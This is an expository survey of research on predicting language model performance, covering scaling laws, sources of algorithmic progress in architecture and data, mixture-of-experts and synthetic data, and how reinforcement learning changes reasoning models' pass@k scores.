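*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed the benchmark scores of 77 published base models from 21 families. Three underlying measures accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but some families reached much higher levels than others with the same compute.

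Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 stronger ones. They accurately predicted scores on two tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. After lowering the compute limit, they also accurately predicted scores on two arithmetic tasks. The predictions also held for 20 models released later. With this many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth S-curves. Earlier studies often had only about five models per curve, which can make an S-curve look like a step.

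However, the method requires the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. It can predict how well a model of a given general ability will do on a harder task, but not how much compute a developer would need to build that model. Predictions from compute alone were much worse, probably because compute is not comparable across model families.

Compute works better when one team trains all the models in the same way. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training runs and models of up to 17 billion parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, accuracy *Q* on each benchmark followed:

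−log Q = A/C^α

where *C* is training compute and *A* and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, *Q* is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. This formula also produces an S-curve. If ten times the compute halved −log *Q*, successive tenfold increases would take a score from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%.

Krajewski and colleagues predicted benchmark scores at up to 6.7 times the compute used to fit their formula. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, with individual errors ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. This looks far more encouraging than Lourie and colleagues' 39%, but Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, allowed S-curves, and left out results within five points of chance. Their formula can therefore predict further improvement once scores have started rising, but they did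 not test whether it can predict when the rise will start.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast scores instead of choosing a formula. Given the first 20% of a training run, it predicted scores on 66 tasks over the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 points. A standard S-curve based on loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss. A version of the network that used only a model's past scores did better on eight of the ten main benchmarks than one that also used the model's average loss. Average loss may therefore add little to past scores when forecasting a particular task. The best version used the probabilities of individual tokens, which can't be recovered from an average. The language models tested were all fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

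Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied what developers achieve after post-training. From about 7,000 model versions, they estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted curves relating this score to compute on older open-weight models, then tested them on newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two points of the intended 98%. Across all six, the curves missed that target by 2.2 points on average, only somewhat better than the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.

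The exceptions were difficult mathematics and instruction following, where newer models kept scoring above the curve for the same pretraining compute, though by less on instruction following. Base models scored far below the curve on these two benchmarks but close to it on a test of knowledge. Pretraining compute is therefore a poor guide to future scores where post-training contributes most.

Loss has a similar limitation. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical losses performed quite differently on tasks. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude from earlier work that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they trained on the same data. Du and colleagues' models did train on the same data, but models from different companies usually do not.

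### When a benchmark runs out of hard questions

A score can level off because models have stopped improving or because the test can no longer measure their improvement. The second has happened with MMLU, on which Lee reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. But the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that also covers many academic subjects, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

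Benchmark scores become less informative as they approach the limit. Under the formula behind the ECI, with a slope of 1, a model's score rises 23 percentage points when its capability goes from equal to the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it. Going from three units above to four adds only 3 points, which could easily be noise.

Time horizons have the same problem, but it appears as a wider range of uncertainty. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests gave little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

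Testing the same models on harder questions of the same kind can usually show why benchmark scores have levelled off. If newer models do better on the harder questions, the old benchmark was too easy to measure their improvement. If their scores stall well below the maximum, the ability has probably levelled off, at least under current training methods.

### Forecasting averages and dates

Broad averages are the easiest scores to forecast from loss, because individual tasks' deviations from their trends partly cancel. If 25 tasks each deviated independently by about 10 points, their average would deviate by about 2. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI used smaller models to predict the new model's average performance on a set of programming problems, although results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

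Forecasting when a particular ability will appear is much harder. OpenAI has listed abilities by loss level for its own models, but a different training dataset could change those levels. Even with a reliable threshold, a forecaster would need to know how much compute it takes to reach that loss, and Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good scaling laws could disagree about this by a factor of 14 or more. Better post-training could also bring the ability sooner without changing the loss. Forecasts improve once an ability starts to show. Ruan and colleagues, using only models that scored slightly above chance, could often predict where performance would rise steeply.

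## Training experiments that separate size, data and architecture

AI developers need much less compute than they did ten years ago to reach a given pretraining loss. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient by 2023. That figure does not show which methods brought the gain, or how much of it came from better text. Training experiments can answer those questions, but so far they have mostly done so for small models.

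### Where the 22,000 came from

Ho and colleagues inferred the figure from published results. They gathered more than 400 language models that researchers had tested on text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. For 231 of them, they knew the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token is worth more every year:

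N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

*Y* is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants *a* and *b* set how fast methods improve. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model with the same number of parameters and tokens, the difference counts in the formula as an improvement in methods.

The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of about 5 to 14 months. At that pace, efficiency would improve 22,000-fold in nearly ten years. That figure is an extrapolation, because Ho and colleagues did not see even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so they concluded that compute had contributed more than methods.

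The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Larger models and better methods also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate in published results. The formula cannot distinguish gains due to better text from gains due to better use of the same text.

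### Replacing one component at a time

To find the missing factors, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after | Keeps the values inside the network in a steady range | 1.87× |
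| AdamW instead of SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the model where each token stands | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms values within each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of each training step over time | under 1.05× |

None of the changes doubled efficiency. The separate gains from four of them multiply to 3.55×, but replacing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution. The size of this effect is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a gain of 2.7× for the four changes.

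The combined gain of 7.9× covers the whole step from an LSTM to the modern transformer. Gundlach and colleagues combined this with rough estimates from other research of the gains from better data, tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs. The total was about 76×, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a power law to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9. Ten times the compute removed about 19% of the loss above that floor for transformers and 14% for LSTMs, a difference that compounds with every tenfold increase. At 2017 levels of compute, the transformer's gain was about 77× according to the fitted curves. A transformer with the four older components had almost the same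 slope as the modern one, so those later changes gave a roughly constant advantage across scales.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives this reconstruction:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
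| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes that matter more at larger scale account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, and better data and tokenizers might explain the gap.

The total is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond them. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×, even if the curves still matched the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well but have done little of this for LSTMs, so the LSTM's slope may look worse than it could be. The two changes still account for most of the gain throughout that range, so their large share is better supported than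 the total.

If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress from new methods came from using more compute to train transformers, which date from 2017, and the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. The gain of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as compute grows, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2× gain over ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extends the LSTM trend may therefore be counting on gains that someone already using a transformer won't get.

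### Crossing model recipes with data sets

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments could not measure gains from better data. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that could measure those gains. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They then trained models using combinations of recipe and text.

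The 2019 recipe came from GPT-2 and the 2025 recipe from OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains text from a crawl of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which text improves models. The researchers looked for the best model size for each combination at each compute budget. Losses on different collections of text are not comparable, so they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

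At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data brought a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× and better model recipes brought 3.7×, which multiply to about 44×. But switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gained 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The researchers still describe data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores at one compute budget. These results can both be true, because effects that add in benchmark points need not multiply in compute.

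Which dataset looks better also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile did worse than OpenWebText, even though the Pile is larger and includes scientific papers, code, patents and court opinions. Little of that material helps with easy questions in ordinary English, and a programming test might have reversed the ranking.

The researchers give several reasons why the result may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so poor text displaces something more useful, whereas a large model may be able to learn from nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to repeat many times. The value of better model recipes may not show up as efficiency in small runs, because many of the changes kept large training runs stable or made them fit in memory, and small runs rarely have those problems.

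### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Most of the gain came from architecture in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment and from data in the grid of recipes and data, but the two experiments covered different changes. Gundlach and colleagues compared methods from 2012 to 2023, a period that includes the move to transformers, the largest gain in their reconstruction. The grid starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so that gain cannot appear in it. The second-largest gain, from choosing model size better, cannot appear either, because the researchers used the best model size for every recipe.

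Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of text and left data out of their reconstruction. Based on earlier research, they estimated that data contributed no more than about 3×, since most older web collections were within 3× of each other. One newer collection has a claimed gain of 10×, which is close to the grid's 12×.

The two experiments give similar results where they overlap. Changes made to the transformer after its invention produced gains of 1.33× to 2.7× in one experiment and 3.7× in the other, both at small scale. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most recent gains came from data, though he saw signs that new architectures and optimizers were starting to contribute more.

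### Mixture-of-experts models

The mixture-of-experts model is the most widely used of these newer architectures. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, called experts, in each layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore be very large in total, while its compute per token depends only on the parameters that token uses.

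Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group to measure how much more efficient mixture-of-experts models are than dense ones. The advantage grew as the models used a smaller share of their experts for each token, and as training compute increased. They predicted that a design using about 3% of its experts would be over seven times as efficient as a dense model at 10²² FLOP. They tested this by training a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower training loss and slightly better benchmark scores with about a seventh of the compute.

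Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant gain of 2× from this design, so they probably understated what architecture can contribute at large scale. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also reports that using a smaller share of the parameters lowers the best achievable loss at every compute budget tested. However, the design saves arithmetic, not memory. The 17.5 billion total parameters in Tian and colleagues' model take up nearly three times as much memory as those of the dense model it matched.

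### Repeated text

Mixture-of-experts models also need more varied text than dense models do. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, kept the total number of training tokens fixed but drew them from ever smaller sets of text, so that models saw the same text up to 1,024 times. Dense models with 80 million parameters got slightly worse at 8 repetitions and much worse beyond 64. Mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters got noticeably worse at 4 repetitions. They were better than the dense models up to 16 repetitions, but worse at 32.

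The damage depended on total parameters rather than active ones, which makes sense if the extra parameters give a model more room to memorize. Jha and colleagues also found that the router's assignment of tokens to experts settles early in training, so each expert keeps seeing the same small part of the repeated text. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped a lot. With enough of it, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even beyond 64 repetitions, though no method matched training on new text throughout.

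Architecture and data therefore interact much more strongly here than in the grid experiment. A developer with plenty of text gains several-fold from a mixture-of-experts design, but one who must repeat a small collection dozens of times may do worse with it. Developers usually repeat only part of their text. When Jha and colleagues repeated academic papers but mixed them with web pages the model saw only once, the repetition did much less harm. Mixing repeated program code with web pages did not help in the same way, possibly because code has less in common with web pages.

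### Filtered text

Filtering removes text that looks useless, such as spam or lists of menu items, and can discard nearly all of a web crawl. It helps small models. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl cites efficiency gains of 6× to 9× from filtering, other data selection and synthetic text, and argues that open projects should spend at least 80% of their compute on data. Filtering can help even when the text is already good. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), further filtering a large high-quality collection raised the scores of models trained on it from 50.1% to 53.8%.

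The benefit of filtering training data may disappear with enough compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of 670 million tokens of raw web text, the strictest of which kept about 2%. They trained models of several sizes on the raw text and on each filtered version for different lengths of time. The raw text gave the worst results with little compute and the best with the most compute. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better on the raw text than on any filtered version. A 15-million-parameter model trained on the raw text showed no sign of catching up with those trained on most of the filtered versions.

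Mohri and colleagues then added documents with their words shuffled. These harmed the smallest model, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than without. They argue that even a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model with enough capacity can learn from it.

This is not a reason for developers to stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues project that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. The projection also extrapolates far beyond their experiments, which used at most 10 billion tokens of raw text and only dense models. But it supports the caution about the grid experiment, that part of the 12× gain from data may apply only to small models.

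### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write new training text, known as synthetic data. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of text. Some mixtures included web pages that a model had rephrased in clearer English or as questions and answers. Others included textbook chapters that a model had written from scratch.

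Kang and colleagues found that, with a large amount of training text, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Larger models benefited from a smaller share of synthetic text. The comparison was with unfiltered web text, so filtering might have brought some of the same gain. The model that did the rephrasing had 7 billion parameters, more than any of the models trained on its output. Epoch AI points out that efficiency estimates usually leave out the compute used to train such a model.

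In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested how much synthetic text can help when real text is limited. They trained models with 300 million parameters on only 200 million real tokens, with no limit on compute. Repeating the real text as well as possible gave a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rephrased versions of each document lowered it to 3.41, which ordinary training would need 1.48 times as much real text to achieve. The gain had nearly levelled off by 32 versions.

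Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised the gain to 1.64×. Inserting written explanations between parts of the original document raised it to 1.80×, with less sign of levelling off. Kang's figure of 5 to 10 times is much higher because it measures how much sooner a model reaches a given loss, while these figures measure savings in real text against a baseline that already repeats that text well.

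Changing how a model is trained can get more out of limited text than rephrasing the text does. At the same scale of 200 million tokens, using larger models, taking stronger measures against memorization, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models together did as well as ordinary training would with 5.17 times as much text. Kim and colleagues found that synthetic text adds to the benefit of averaging. Both results come from tiny collections of text, so they don't show how much either method would help a developer who already has trillions of tokens.

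### Small models trained on far more text

Recent models train on many more than the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) lists the figures needed to calculate this ratio for four open mixture-of-experts models.

| Base model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,400 |
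| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 680 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 490 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 360 |

Part of the difference comes from the architecture. Tian and colleagues' fitted curves imply that, at 10²² FLOP, a mixture-of-experts model does best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. Even allowing for this, the ratios are many times higher than would be best for training alone. The usual reason is the cost of running the model, including during RL, which requires a very large number of attempts. In an interview, Reiner Pope, the head of the chip company MatX, estimates that RL may lead developers to use 100 times as many tokens as they would under the Chinchilla rule.

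The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the trade-off between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. A dense model with 49 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens should reach the same loss as one with about 170 billion parameters trained with a third as much compute. The smaller model, however, uses less than a third as much compute for each token it processes or generates. This estimate extends the formula far beyond the experiments behind it. Training a smaller model for longer also requires more text, which makes it harder to filter the data strictly.

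### One company's efficiency figures

Magic, a small company building programming agents, reports much larger gains from its own tests. It measured loss per byte of text instead of per token to compare models with different tokenizers. By this measure, its latest recipe matches DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. A run with ten times as much compute reached a lower loss than any of the open base models it tested.

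The gain varies with the type of text and the model used for comparison. Against V4 Pro, it was 48× on private program code, 45× on recent research papers and 127× on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Against Nemotron 3 Ultra, the gain on the mathematics solutions was only 15×. Magic gives less priority to subjects such as local news and sports, so its advantage on general text may be smaller.

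Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, but does not say how much each contributed. Some of the gain could also come from a different choice of model size. By the rough calculation above, V4 Pro may have been trained with about three times as much compute as its loss required, to make it cheaper to run. If Magic's models are closer to the size that minimizes training compute, that alone would explain a factor of about three. Magic does not publish their sizes.

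### From tiny runs to large models

The largest runs in the grid experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of what DeepSeek V4 Pro used. Gains measured at small scale often change at larger scale. Magic found that many ideas that improve tiny models do nothing for large ones, and that it could remove some standard features without harming large models. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as saying much the same about innovations at OpenAI. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could also make small models worse and large ones better. This error is harder to notice, because researchers who test only small models would reject the method.

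A single small run is therefore weak evidence about a large model, but a series of runs at increasing scale can show whether a gain is growing or shrinking. Magic tests each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps it if the trend suggests it will help at scale. By this standard, the evidence favours mixture-of-experts designs at larger scale, as long as new text is available, and suggests that strict filtering will matter less. The later changes to the transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested seem to give the same small gain at every size, at least up to 29 million parameters.

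Trends can also change at larger scales, so the best check is to predict the result of a much larger run and then carry it out. Few researchers outside the large companies can afford this. Tian and colleagues did it for mixture-of-experts models. Training the dense model in their comparison took about 4 × 10²² FLOP, thousands of times more than the grid's largest runs but less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek V4 Pro took.

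## Experiments on reinforcement learning and other post-training

Gains like o3's over GPT-4o probably came largely from reinforcement learning (RL), so pretraining experiments cannot explain them. Experiments with smaller models show how RL produces such gains, how the gains grow with compute, and whether they reflect new abilities.

### How RL on checkable tasks works

Typical checkable tasks are mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks that come with tests. A widely used method called GRPO repeats four steps:

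1. The model attempts the same problem several times. Its choice of tokens is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training procedure compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

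The strength of the adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.9. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model trained with RL therefore learns the least from problems beyond its current ability.

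Fine-tuning on examples works more like pretraining than RL does, because the model learns to predict each token of an answer that a person or another model has written. In distillation, a stronger model writes the answers, so the weaker one can learn from solutions it would never have found. RL doesn't need written answers, just a way to check the model's own, but it can strengthen only what the model already sometimes produces.

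Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities more than RL does. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on mathematics lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. This is probably because RL trains the model on its own text, which changes the model less.

### An S-shaped curve

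Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to measure how RL gains grow with compute. Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. They then applied RL on about 52,000 mathematics problems and regularly tested the model on 1,000 others from the same collection. After an initial period, the share of correct attempts *R* followed an S-shaped curve:

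R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

*C* is the RL compute used so far, and R₀ is the share of correct attempts at the start. *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half, with a ceiling of 0.645, C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours and *B* of 1.70. On this fit, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so the second half of the run added only about 5% of the gain. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes only about 13 times as much compute, whereas pretraining loss has kept falling over many orders of magnitude of compute.

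The ceiling is an extrapolation. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same results, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, which the rest of the run contradicted. The S-curve matched the rest of the run much better, but they tested it over only a doubling of compute. The curve also assumes that the model, the problems and the training method stay the same.

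### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Changing the training method can raise the ceiling, or it can bring the model to the same ceiling with less compute. These are some of the fitted curves from Khatri and colleagues:

| RL run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,500 |
| Same model, longer reasoning allowed | 0.645 | 11,300 |
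| Same model, more attempts per training step | 0.645 | 10,900 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,200 |

Repeated runs differed by up to about 0.02, so the first increase in the ceiling is probably real but not large. Longer reasoning and larger batches both slowed the early gains, so a researcher who compared the settings after 2,000 GPU-hours would have chosen those with the lower ceiling.

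Other changes mainly saved compute. One let some chips generate new attempts while others updated the model, so neither group had to wait for the other. The model reached about the same performance ceiling sooner.

As with size and tools in the invented example, whether a change raises the ceiling also depends on the rest of the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version. In the final version, undoing that change affected Scout but made almost no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, apparently because other changes had already made training more stable.

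### Microsoft's longer climb

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes gains from reinforcement learning (RL) that continued for thousands of training steps. The gains were roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of training added about the same number of points. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Its base model had never trained on written-out reasoning from other models, so it had to learn to write out its reasoning during RL. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

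These results don't necessarily conflict with an S-curve. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and a score with a maximum of 100% can't rise log-linearly forever. Microsoft AI also changed several things that Khatri's team held fixed. It raised the maximum length of an answer in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, improved the training method, and moved to newer base models.

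Microsoft AI transferred the gains to a new base model by fine-tuning it on roughly a million successful solutions from earlier RL runs, then resumed RL. It used the same procedure, called self-distillation, to recover when training collapsed. Solutions from several late stages of training worked better than solutions from the final stage alone, possibly because they were more varied. The sustained improvement may therefore consist of several S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. This is good evidence that a developer can sustain gains from RL, but it does not show how much of the improvement would have come from more RL compute alone.

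### New ability or better use of old ability

To test whether RL only elicits abilities latent in the base model, researchers usually measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. If RL raised its success rate to 50%, pass@1 would rise by 49 points and pass@256 by only 8. A large gain in pass@1 with little change in pass@256 therefore suggests that the model could already solve the problems and now does so more often.

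Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they started from caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

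| RL steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. Much of the later gain was therefore specific to problems the model had trained on. Over the same period, the model could solve fewer new problems within 256 attempts. RL reinforces the solutions that succeed most often, and rarer ones can disappear.

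Yue and colleagues checked whether a base model given hundreds of attempts was simply guessing the right number. They read its solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also held for programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

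Later work on small models supports the view that RL mainly brings out existing ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly only after RL, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a few well-chosen opening tokens can make a base model start reasoning.

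### Longer training and what it adds

A 2025 project called ProRL reached the opposite conclusion. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. On this view, earlier RL runs were too short to produce new strategies.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, ran an experiment that helps to explain the disagreement. Small models learned two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The test problems combined two to four of these operations. Some models also saw 100 or 300 examples of combined operations before RL. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, which could do each operation perfectly on its own:

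| Combined examples seen before RL | pass@1, before and after RL | pass@64, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

With no examples, the model never produced a correct combination, so RL had no successes to reinforce. With 100 examples, it succeeded occasionally, and RL then enabled it to solve many new problems that it had failed in all 64 earlier attempts. With 300, it could already solve most problems, and RL mainly made it more reliable. The same RL procedure can therefore appear to have different effects depending on what the model can do beforehand.

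RL can work even when the model starts with very few successes. Another model, Gemma-3-1B, failed every test problem before RL even though it could perform both operations. Its score rose to 48% because it had happened to solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems. A pass@k of zero on the test therefore doesn't prove that RL will fail, because a rare success on one training problem can teach the model something it can use on others.

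When a model never solves a problem, a little distillation can supply successful solutions. In Cai and colleagues' tests on five models, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. They then added three rounds in which each model first learned from a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability or just beyond it. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. The new solutions came from the teacher, as in Yue's distillation result, but RL made the model use them more consistently.

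Bansal and colleagues found that RL applied directly to partly pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while fine-tuning followed by RL mostly raised pass@1. The pass@32 gain is weaker evidence against Yue's conclusion than it seems, because some of the curves in Yue's experiments crossed only after more than 32 attempts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features related to reasoning that became active only during RL. These features are evidence that the model changed internally, but they don't show that it could solve problems it couldn't solve before.

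The most direct check on released models comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, who compared 20 RL-trained models with the reasoning models they started from. Each model made eight attempts at every problem, with a limit on the number of tokens. Yang divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing means giving an answer before the tokens run out.
- Reliability means being right more often when the model does finish.
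- Reach means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the reverse.

When answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing the answer accounted for 82% of the combined change in finishing and reliability. The starting models closed most of that gap without RL when given more tokens. When the starting model already had enough tokens, RL mostly improved reliability. The gain in reach never exceeded 2.1 points. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, just five still looked like real gains after more attempts and closer reading.

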